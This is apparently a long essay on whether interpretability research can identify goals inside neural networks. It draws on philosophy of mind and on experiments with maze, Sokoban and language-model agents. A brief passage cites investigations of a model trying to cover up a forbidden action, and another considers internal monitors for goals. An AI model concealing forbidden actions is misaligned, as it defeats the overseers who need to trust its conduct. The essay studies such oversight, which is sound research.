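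Models that use tools do act, and in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when it fails. They agree that it is natural to describe such agents as having beliefs and desires. But they note that a small change in the prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have goals. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour. A researcher who accepts the first answer should look for goals mainly in the activations, and one who accepts the second should look for a standing goal in the weights.

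### Can interpretability discover mental states?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) say that language models have beliefs and goals, but that we shouldn't rely on mechanistic interpretability to find them. They argue that detecting an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have the corresponding mental state.

To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. When she talks, she usually takes a remembered sentence and swaps a few words, and the module only occasionally corrects these shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think she is still following the rules, although someone who scanned her brain while she was speaking would find only the shortcuts. They add that the module needn't be in her head. A linguist who corrected her would do just as well, and so might the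 habits of her community.

This is fairly convincing for grammar, because the rules of a language are a standard of correctness that speakers share, but it is less convincing for goals. Suppose a mouse has only the rule of thumb "turn towards yellow", and its trainers adjusted the rule whenever it missed the cheese. By analogy with the speaker, the mouse would be aiming at cheese. But Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for reaching a yellow line, and it later went for a yellow gem instead of a red line. If the trainers' corrections had fixed its goal, we would have to say that it was trying to reach the line and kept going to the gem by mistake. We could then no longer distinguish what people trained a system to do from what it is trying to do, which matters if training can go wrong.

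To show that detection isn't sufficient, Cappelen and Dever describe a researcher who works out which image most strongly activates part of a network. The image looks like a dog's snout, so she concludes that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But she supplied that interpretation herself. The image is only an arrangement of pixels, and something about the network has to make it an image *of* a snout. Similarly, if an Argentina-shaped pattern of neurons lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

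Cappelen and Dever are right that an image and a label are not enough to show what a system represents. But they allow that an image might be of snouts because snouts reliably cause it, and a researcher can test for that. She can also stimulate the pattern and see what happens. If stimulating the Argentina-shaped pattern made you talk about Buenos Aires, the claim that it represents Argentina would be much harder to dismiss. Cappelen and Dever accept that such findings, combined with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what a system represents. So their argument shows that interpretability can't discover mental states by itself, but it doesn't rule out that interpretability can help.

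### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth may be alike inside in every way that seems relevant, but her word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ. As Chalmers explains, this persuaded many philosophers that the contents of beliefs depend on a person's environment. The same seems to be true of desires. If she wants water, XYZ won't satisfy her desire, though it would satisfy her double's.

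If this is right, two systems can be in the same internal state and have different goals, so a goal with that sort of content neither is an internal state nor supervenes on one. Philosophers had to imagine perfect duplicates, but anyone can make an exact duplicate of a neural network by copying a file.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point with a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They compare the mouse to a therapist's client who is searching for recognition without knowing it, and to an astronaut heading for the Evening Star who learns that it is Venus. In their view, a goal is partly defined by the environment, so it may not be fully encoded inside the system.

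The mouse may want cheese and recognise it by its colour, as people once recognised water without knowing any chemistry, or it may want yellow things, and the cheese happened to be yellow. Only the first description supports externalism. Someone who wanted water and found that she had been drinking XYZ might agree that she hadn't got what she wanted. Similarly, if the mouse nibbles a yellow ball, leaves it and starts looking for white cheese, we have some reason to say that it wanted cheese all along. If it just keeps collecting yellow balls, it's hard to see why its goal should be cheese. So even if content depends on the environment, the mouse may need some way of telling that it has got the wrong thing before it can want cheese rather than anything yellow.

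Chalmers suggests three ways for interpretability to accommodate externalism.

- An interpreter can use facts about the environment as well as facts about the system. To interpret the robots, a researcher would record the values of g and find out what the yellow blocks are made of. It may be hard to know in advance which facts matter, and some may be unknown.
- An interpreter can stick to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Both robots then have the goal of reaching the yellow thing. Chalmers thinks that all mental states have narrow content in addition to the "wide" content that depends on the environment.
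- An interpreter can use facts about the environment where they are available and fall back on fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water.

Having a goal could be the same as being in an internal state only if the goal's content is narrow. Narrow content also predicts behaviour better, because if someone swapped the two robots, each would behave as the other had. Wide content matters more for the consequences. Although the robots' networks are identical, the owner of the cheese has something to lose and the owner of the wax may not.

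It isn't obvious how narrow such content has to be. Suppose a third robot has the same network, but its camera sends the signal for yellow whenever it sees blue. The same activations that take the other robots to yellow things take this one to blue things. If only the network counts as inside the system, "the yellow thing" is too wide a description of the goal all three share, because it depends on the camera. We could count the camera as part of the system, which is natural for a robot. A language model has no such obvious boundary, because it might receive the same text from a person, a program or another model.

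### Networks without separate beliefs

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a different reason to doubt that goals are internal states. In one of their examples, Alice wants to talk to her research assistant and to send some e-mails, and she can do both at her office. When she goes there, it makes sense to ask whether she acted on only one of these desires. So we ordinarily treat beliefs and desires as separate states, each of which can be active without the others.

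They then trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Information about all the sentences was spread across the same weights, so no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights were different throughout. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs and desires as we ordinarily think of them.

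The argument moves too quickly from "every part is involved in everything" to "nothing is separate". Suppose two activations both depend on how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese, c, and how strongly it avoids walls, w:

a₁ = c + w and a₂ = c − w

Both activations in this small network depend on c, the attraction to cheese, and on w. A researcher can still change either quantity without changing the other, because c is half the sum of the activations and w is half their difference. For example, if c = 3 and w = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Adding 2 to both raises c to 5 and leaves w at 1.

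Later researchers have found many states in real networks that they can identify and change in roughly this way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers edited the activations for a square, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Researchers studied the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a short list of active "features". The autoencoder that Chalmers discusses had 34 million possible features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

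These are mostly occurrent states, while the 1990 argument was about stored ones. The evidence about weights is more mixed. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it, as if a single stored belief had changed. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Goldstein and Levinstein also mention work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses thousands of very specific rules rather than a few general ones.

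Even the separate features may not be unique. Williams and colleagues explain that the number of features depends on the autoencoder's setup, and that there is no principled way to choose between the results. They think this is a problem only if we assume that each network has one true set of parts. If it doesn't, there may be no fact about how many separate states it contains, though some ways of dividing it will still better predict what happens when someone changes one of the parts.

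So the later findings undermine the claim that neural networks can't have separate, individually active states, but they don't show that any of those states are goals. Chalmers observes that it isn't obvious from the published work that sparse autoencoders find attitudes like goals, and not just concepts like the bridge. He also doubts that attitudes require an architecture built around them, and thinks a network could have them without storing each one separately.

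### What makes a vector about cheese?

Representationalists such as Fodor and Fred Dretske think that a system can't have a belief or a desire unless it has an internal state that represents the right thing and plays the right causal role. On this view, the mouse that looks up its moves has no goal. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that various philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that the state carries information about what it represents, causes the system's behaviour, takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and results from a process like natural selection.

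Meeting the conditions doesn't settle what a state represents, and the theories can disagree about it. In the training mazes, g carries exactly as much information about where the cheese is as about where the yellow thing is. If the values of g are arranged like the places in the maze, they correspond to the places and not to what is in them. So neither the information g carries in training nor its structure determines whether it represents the cheese or the yellow thing.

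Fodor's theory does distinguish between the internal state g being about cheese and its being about yellow things. A mule painted with stripes may make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. Zebras would still make her think it if painted mules didn't, so "zebra" means zebra. By the same reasoning, g is about yellow things if cheese affects it only because cheese is yellow, and yellow things would still affect it if cheese didn't.

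Theories based on selection can support different answers about what g represents. The trainers rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, and g survived training because it led the mouse there, so perhaps g represents the position of the cheese. But Goldstein and Levinstein also describe Karen Neander's view of toads, whose visual systems respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these responses caught more flies, yet Neander holds that the visual states represent such objects, not flies. On that model, g represents the position of something yellow.

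Goldstein and Levinstein think training is enough like natural selection for such theories to apply to networks. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces the error, but they don't think this difference matters. Both are processes of optimisation, and in both we can distinguish success from malfunction.

If content depends on history, though, a network with no history has no content. Suppose a random number generator produced the mouse's exact weights by chance. This mouse would still go to the cheese and find its way round new walls, and we could redirect it by overwriting g. It seems perverse to say that it has no goal. History may help us decide whether a network is working as it should, but we don't need it to predict where the mouse will go.

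Goldstein and Levinstein argue that having a desire takes more than representing the world, because a desire also has to guide action in a fairly stable way. They find the evidence that language models meet this requirement inconclusive. They think representationalists will be able to settle whether the models have desires more easily than interpretationists will, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but only limited evidence from its behaviour.

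### An internal state with an outside content

Representationalists therefore require an internal state, but most of them don't think the state alone determines what it represents. In Williams and colleagues' terms, g may be the vehicle, but philosophers disagree about whether its content depends on the inputs, the outputs, the training examples or the other vehicles in the network.

Davidson compared mental states to sunburn. A sunburn is a condition of the skin that a doctor can point to, but it is a sunburn only because the sun caused it. An otherwise identical burn from a lamp would not be a sunburn. So each sunburn is a state of the skin, but being sunburnt is not the same property as having skin in that state.

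Goals might be like this. We could say that a system x has the goal of reaching c if and only if there is some internal state v such that:

- x is in v,
- v plays the goal role in x, and
- v represents c.

The bird network meets the first condition but not the second, because it has g but nothing for g to steer. The robot in the building with the wax meets the first two conditions, but perhaps not the third if c is cheese. In the original mouse, g may meet all three. If so, the researcher can say she has found the state that is the mouse's goal, in Lewis's sense, while accepting that having the goal is a relation between that state, the rest of the network and something outside it.

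On this position, identical networks can have different goals, as the externalist holds, but a goal still needs an internal vehicle, as the representationalist holds. An interpretationist will still object that it excludes the mouse with the table, and agreement about how both mice work would not settle that dispute.

It also limits where an identity like "in this network, the goal is g" holds. Lewis restricted such identities to a kind of system. If content is wide, they must also be restricted to certain surroundings. For example, in this network *and in buildings where the yellow things are cheese*, having g's top-left values is aiming at cheese in the top left corner. An engineer who labels her alarm "heading for the cheese" will then have to relabel it when the robot moves to the other building, although nothing in the network has changed. The label "heading for something yellow" would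 be right in both buildings.

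## What goal-like states have been found inside trained networks?

The mouse with the vector g is hypothetical, but in 2023 Mini and colleagues studied a real network much like it. The network has 3.5 million weights, and Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to nearly the same moves.

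When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes, looking at the fork where the two routes split. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, one of the three, helped predict the network's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. So the network seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long.

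About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven that had high values where the cheese was, so the cheese's location can be read from them without a probe.

They then tested whether these channels affect behaviour by copying in their activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry some other information too.

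Changing one activation by hand, out of 32,768, was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step of the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the network has about a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about where the cheese is.

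These experiments support the first two readings of "we found the goal", since the channels can be decoded and help cause the behaviour. But the channels look more like a record of where the cheese is than the aim of getting it. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the network ignored the location those activations marked, just as it often ignored real cheese there. The hypothetical mouse's goal state had to indicate whichever object the mouse went to, whereas these channels mark the cheese even when the network goes somewhere else.

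Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as if the network had not seen any. Adding it made no difference. If the vector represented wanting cheese, one would expect adding it to make the network keener, unless the network already wanted cheese as much as it could. A signal that cheese is present, however, would be redundant when the cheese is already in view.

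### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Two studies from 2025 examined networks of the same design that play the game well. Each network passes its view of the board through three layers three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next. Its designers gave it no way of simulating the game, but it plays better when given extra time before the first move, which suggests that it plans.

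In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as it waited.

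To test whether these plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with vectors from untrained probes.

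| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between untrained probes, but trained probes did better on average in every comparison. This is good evidence that the decoded plans help cause the agent's moves.

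After a successful intervention, however, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so Bush and colleagues had changed the agent's plan but not its goal. If anything, the experiment suggests that whatever makes the agent put boxes on targets was somewhere else and kept working.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plans. They identified 59 of their network's 96 channels as "path channels". In a path channel for "right", for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to a random 37 of the path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels.

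Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They conclude that the earlier probes had found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. This seems too strong for box movements, where the probe did nearly as well as the channels.

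Because they could read the plan directly, they could also trace how the weights produce it:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets on the board and start a short path next to each.
2. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
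4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This suggests that the standing goal might lie in the network's weights, which presumably make certain squares targets for this agent by starting paths that lead to them, while obstacles end paths. The network also has eight channels that mostly register where the targets are, but a network could register targets without acting on them. One could test the role of the weights by changing them so that paths start from some other kind of square, and checking whether the agent begins pushing boxes there. If it did, and still found its way around obstacles, those weights would be a much better candidate for the standing goal than any record of where the targets are.

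The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training and tends to take short routes, but this preference has no internal state of its own. The activations along a path do not become weaker as the path gets longer. The network follows whichever path joins up first, which is usually a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Anyone watching the agent could see its preference for short routes, but someone who searched the activations for a mark of each route's length would not find one.

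Taufeeque and colleagues say they found a learned value function, an internal estimate of how good each action is. They also call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues its own goals through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong. The path channels are a value function only in a loose sense, as they acknowledge, because the activations don't track the reward. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds. This gives some support for a type identity between plans and activations in networks of this design, but not yet between goals and activations.

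### A language model on a grid

Language models are a different case, because a user can give one a goal in a sentence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mazes written out in symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. The prompt asked the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with only one route between any two squares.

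The model usually made a good move, but less often when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping A and G, made no significant difference. So its success did not depend on a bias toward one direction or corner, unlike the success of the network that went to the top right.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model had an internal map by training probes on its activations from just before it began to reason and just after it had finished. Given these activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe was trained to predict whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, classified 75.7% of squares correctly, its highest accuracy on any grid size. A linear probe classified 39.1% correctly on the same grids. Any map the model has is therefore not stored in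 the simple form of one direction for each fact.

The non-linear probe identified the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid. This figure overstates the probe's precision, because it also labelled nearby squares as the goal. When Arghal and colleagues took only the square that the probe rated most likely, that square was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The model's activations therefore carry fairly good information about roughly where the goal is.

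### Did the model act on the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues next compared the model's moves with the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They take this to mean that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

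That may be so, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map explained the model's moves less well than the real grid did. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61–87% of cases, depending on the size. In those cases the error was presumably in the probe's map, not the model's.

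Chance may also account for some of the agreement about mistakes. In an open grid with G above and to the right, both "up" and "right" are optimal, so a move will often be optimal even on a map with G in the wrong place. The share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map averaged 57.9%, but it was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the densest mazes, where only one move is ever optimal. Arghal and colleagues also allowed for the map's imprecision by counting a move as optimal if it was optimal for any of several likely positions of A and G. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the real grid did, but including more positions was bound to increase the number of moves they explained.

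After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and it was worse at finding the goal. The next move became easier to decode. A separate probe for plans predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, this probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. One explanation is that the model needs the map while it is working out what to do, and only the answer afterwards. If so, a monitor for the location of the goal would work best before the model starts to reason, which may be well before it acts.

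The interventions were less successful than those on the Sokoban networks. The single-layer patches that never changed the model's move covered three layers and four places: the whole grid, only the squares that differed between the two runs, the point just before the reasoning, and the point just after it. For each pair of runs, Arghal and colleagues chose grids with no optimal move in common.

Copying in all the layers at once, either in the grid or just before the answer, did change the move. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid, in every layer, is much like showing it another grid. The result confirms that the model uses the grid, which its success had already shown, but doesn't identify a state that represents the goal. The negative results don't rule out such a state either, because if several layers hold the same information, changing one of them may have no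 effect, as when the mouse had a second copy of g.

This study supports the first reading of "we found the goal" for the location of G, but gives little support to the second. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open.

### Where G is and what the model wants

Even a perfect map with a perfect causal role would not show that the probe had found the model's aim. A model prompted to stay as far from G as possible would have the opposite aim, but it would still have to represent where G was, and the same probe could presumably find that location.

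A researcher could separate three easily confused things by varying both the instruction and the grid. In a small open grid with G in one of two opposite corners, the three would vary as follows.

| G's corner | Instruction | Record of where G is | Attitude to G | Where the agent is heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Go to G | Top left | Approach | Top left |
| Top left | Keep away from G | Top left | Avoid | Bottom right |
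| Bottom right | Go to G | Bottom right | Approach | Bottom right |
| Bottom right | Keep away from G | Bottom right | Avoid | Top left |

The record of where G is resembles a belief, like the robot aeroplane's map. The instruction supplies the attitude to G, which should be the same wherever G is. The last column is the occurrent goal of reaching a particular spot, which is what g was supposed to be. In the grids that Arghal and colleagues used for their probes, the instruction was always to go to G, so the recorded location always matched the destination. No probe trained on those grids could tell the two apart.

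In one of their behavioural tests, a locked door blocks the way to G, and the agent must first fetch a key. The model always succeeded. This grid could separate the agent's immediate destination from G, because the destination is the key until the agent has it. A probe that pointed to the key at first and to G afterwards would have found the immediate destination. If it pointed to G throughout, it would have found either G's location or the longer-term goal of getting there, and distinguishing those two would still require changing the instruction.

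The maze network sometimes ignored the cheese, and those mazes showed that the eleven channels track the cheese rather than where the network is heading. In the Sokoban networks, different channels represent the targets and the path to them, so researchers can say something about how the two are connected.

### Directions for values

Some researchers have recently searched language models for internal states that represent values instead of locations. A value isn't tied to any object in view, so a state that represents one is less likely to be just a record of where something is.

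*BACH-V* (2026) uses the same direction to detect a value and to change it. A probe first learns a direction w that indicates when a text involves the value. The researchers then add a multiple of w to the model's activations x:

x → x + αkw

Here k adjusts for the length of w, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers give the model the same choice many times at several values of α and record the proportion of times it picks each option. If those proportions change with α, the direction affects the choice.

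A test like this can support a causal claim about the model's choices, which a probe cannot. But changing those choices by pushing the model along w doesn't show that the model normally relies on w. To show that, one would also have to remove w from its activations and see whether its ordinary choices change. The test also has a problem like the one about G. A model writing dialogue for a greedy character has to represent greed, and pushing it further in that direction may change which character it plays without changing its own goals, if it has any.

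Pushing a model towards one value may also affect others. If u and v are directions of length 1 for two values, adding αu changes the reading for v by α times the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, the reading for v rises half as much as the reading for u. At 90 degrees it doesn't change, and at 120 degrees it falls by half as much as the reading for u rises.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) tests whether such directions are arranged as theories of human values predict, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposed. With the methods that best reflected this arrangement, steering a model towards one value also improved its accuracy on compatible values and suppressed opposing ones. The arrangement was clearer in larger and more recent model families, and less clear in models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

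This is evidence that the directions are meaningfully related, and it supports the second reading in that pushing on them changes behaviour. But it counts somewhat against the idea that each value is a separate internal state. If a researcher can't strengthen one value without strengthening its neighbours, the better candidate for a motivational state may be the model's position in the whole space of values. Lewis made the same point about beliefs stored as a map, no part of which shows only one thing.

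### Is there one goal to find?

In all these experiments, researchers looked for a goal they had in mind beforehand, but the networks don't always behave as though they had only one. The maze network went for the cheese or the corner depending on the distances. Arghal and colleagues found something similar in a language model when they removed the locked door but left the now useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having. If so, the instruction to reach G was competing with an older habit, and a complete map of where G was would not have predicted the detours.

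We can describe the maze network as having two goals that take turns, or as having one ranking in which cheese loses value as it gets further away. Mini and colleagues made a second vector that drew the network towards the top right. When they added this vector while subtracting the cheese vector, each change had its usual effect. The attraction of the corner and the response to cheese can therefore be changed separately, which fits the first description a little better. This isn't conclusive, because the scores of two items in a single ranking can also be changed separately.

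The question is more pressing for large language models, because developers try to give them a stable character. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's attempts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. If a single internal state determined Claude's goals in every context, and training had changed that state, Claude's behaviour should have changed across a broad range of contexts.

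One explanation is that the model has no such state, only many dispositions that different kinds of situations bring out. Another is that it does have one, but training left it unchanged and added exceptions for situations like those in the training data, much as a person can learn to be polite to customers without becoming kinder. If the first explanation is right, researchers would need to search each context separately, and an identity such as "in this network, the goal is g" would hold only for some of the network's inputs. If the second is right, some internal state should have similar effects on choices in contexts that have little in common, both before and after the training.

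Both searches are hard to begin because a probe needs labelled examples. Arghal and colleagues could train one to find the goal square because they had put the G there and so knew its location. Lindsey describes investigations that start instead from something a model has done, such as trying to cover up a forbidden action. The investigators then try to work out what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in the context led to its decision. Such an investigation can find the cause of one action without showing whether the same cause operates elsewhere.

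## What would an interpretability study have to show?

Tracing one bad action to its cause is a long way from finding a goal. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the vector g really is the mouse's goal. The accounts of identity and the experiments on real networks suggest that she would have to establish seven things:

1. The state carries information about what the system is aiming at. Without this, she has nothing to call a goal.
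2. The system uses that information. This excludes states that only reflect the goal, like a "power on" light.
3. The state has the other causes and effects of a goal too. Redirecting the mouse is not enough, because overwriting its map of the walls can also do that.
4. The state is a goal and not a belief about the same thing, or just a concept of it.
5. The state and the aim go together in new cases, including ones she creates by intervening. This excludes accidents of training, such as the cheese always being yellow.
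6. No other state fits the role equally well, since Lewis's argument needs a single occupant.
7. The claim has a stated range of systems and inputs. Otherwise one unusual network is enough to refute it.

### Information and use

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

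Harding tests for information by training a probe and trying it on new inputs. A successful probe gives a minimum for how much information there is. If Z is the mouse's destination, the information g carries about it is

I(Z; g) = H(Z) − H(Z | g)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the destination before anyone looks at g, and H(Z | g) is the uncertainty that remains after. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability), can't be lower than H(Z | g). If the mouse is equally likely to head for any of four corners, H(Z) is 2 bits, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits shows that g carries at least 1.7 bits about the corner. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that g lacks this information, because a better probe might have succeeded.

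To test whether a system uses a piece of information, the researcher removes it and checks whether the system gets worse in the expected way. In an example Harding discusses, a language model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children", and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing the information about whether the subject is singular makes the model split evenly between the two, it was probably using that information. If it switches to 99% "was", the intervention has changed something else. Similarly, a mouse that has lost only the information about its destination should wander along the open corridors. If it starts walking into walls, the researcher has damaged its map as well.

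Nobody knows how the later layers read g, so a researcher may erase everything her own probe can detect and leave the same information in another form that those layers still use. Harding suggests training many probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. The information counts as reduced only if the predictions of all these probes become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties, such as the position of the walls, stay much the same.

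Barez and colleagues propose three scores for causal claims. Necessity is the share of performance a system loses when researchers replace the state's activations with neutral ones. Sufficiency is the share it keeps when they neutralise everything else. Specificity compares the state's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours. They recommend comparing the first two scores with those of random components of the same size. They also warn that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve, because many behaviours depend on redundant pathways. A low necessity score for g might therefore mean only that other pathways in the mouse can produce the same behaviour.

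### A false belief or an unwanted goal?

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. For example, a language model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If correcting that representation makes the model accept the sentence, the explanation was probably right. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves.

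The test has a different problem when applied to goals, because it can't distinguish a false belief from a goal the trainers didn't want. Suppose there is white cheese at the top left and a yellow ball at the bottom right. The vector g has its bottom-right values, and the mouse goes to the ball. The researcher "corrects" g to its top-left values, and the mouse gets the cheese. We'd expect this if g were a mistaken record of where the cheese is. But we'd also expect it if g were the goal and the mouse wanted the ball, because the change is an improvement only by the trainers' standard.

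An interpretability study would have to distinguish goals from concepts and beliefs, as Chalmers does. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system can also represent a whole proposition without believing or wanting it, because it is only supposing it. Supposition is easy to overlook in a system that plans. The Sokoban networks start paths and erase the ones that lead nowhere, so a network can briefly represent a place without ever having it as a goal.

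To separate goals from beliefs, the researcher needs to change what the mouse seeks while keeping the facts about the maze the same. She could train a mouse to approach the cheese when a light in the picture is green and avoid it when the light is red. A record of the cheese's location should have the same value in both cases, whereas a goal state should change with the light. Further training might change what g does, though, so it would be better to use something that already affects what the original mouse seeks. In the real maze network, the distance to the cheese had this effect, which helped show that the eleven cheese channels did not represent the network's destination.

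### Swapping a goal between two mazes

Causal abstraction combines many of these tests. Researchers build a simple causal model, with one variable for the goal and another for the map, and test whether it predicts how the network will respond to interventions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from the values of other variables. Run(M) is the set of values that results from running the model M. An intervention i changes some of the functions, for example by fixing a variable at a constant, and Mᵢ is the model after that change.

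Let L be the detailed model, here the network, and H the simple one. We need a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. Between them they have to cover all of H's states and the interventions on H that we are interested in. H is then an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

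We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

For the mouse, H could have four variables: the picture, the goal D, the map W and the step S. S is the first step of the shortest open route to D, given W. The translation τ takes the value of D from g and the value of W from the map vector m.

An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose there are two three-by-three mazes, each with a mouse in the middle square. In maze A, the cheese is in the square to the mouse's left, and walls separate the square to the mouse's right from the middle square and from the square above it. Maze B has no walls, and the cheese is in the square to the mouse's right.

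1. Run the network on A. The mouse steps left.
2. Run it on B. The mouse steps right. Save the values of g.
3. Run it on A again, but overwrite g with the saved values.
4. Run H with the same change. D is now the square on the right, and W still contains the walls of maze A. The only open route goes down, right and up, so H predicts a step down.
5. Check whether the mouse steps down.

The mouse didn't step down in either of the original runs, so a step down would be good evidence that g carries a destination, which the network combines with its own map. If the mouse tried to step right, into the wall, g would look more like a decision to go right.

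Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what H predicts. Swaps for which H predicts no change in the step add little evidence, since a network that did not use g would also match the prediction.

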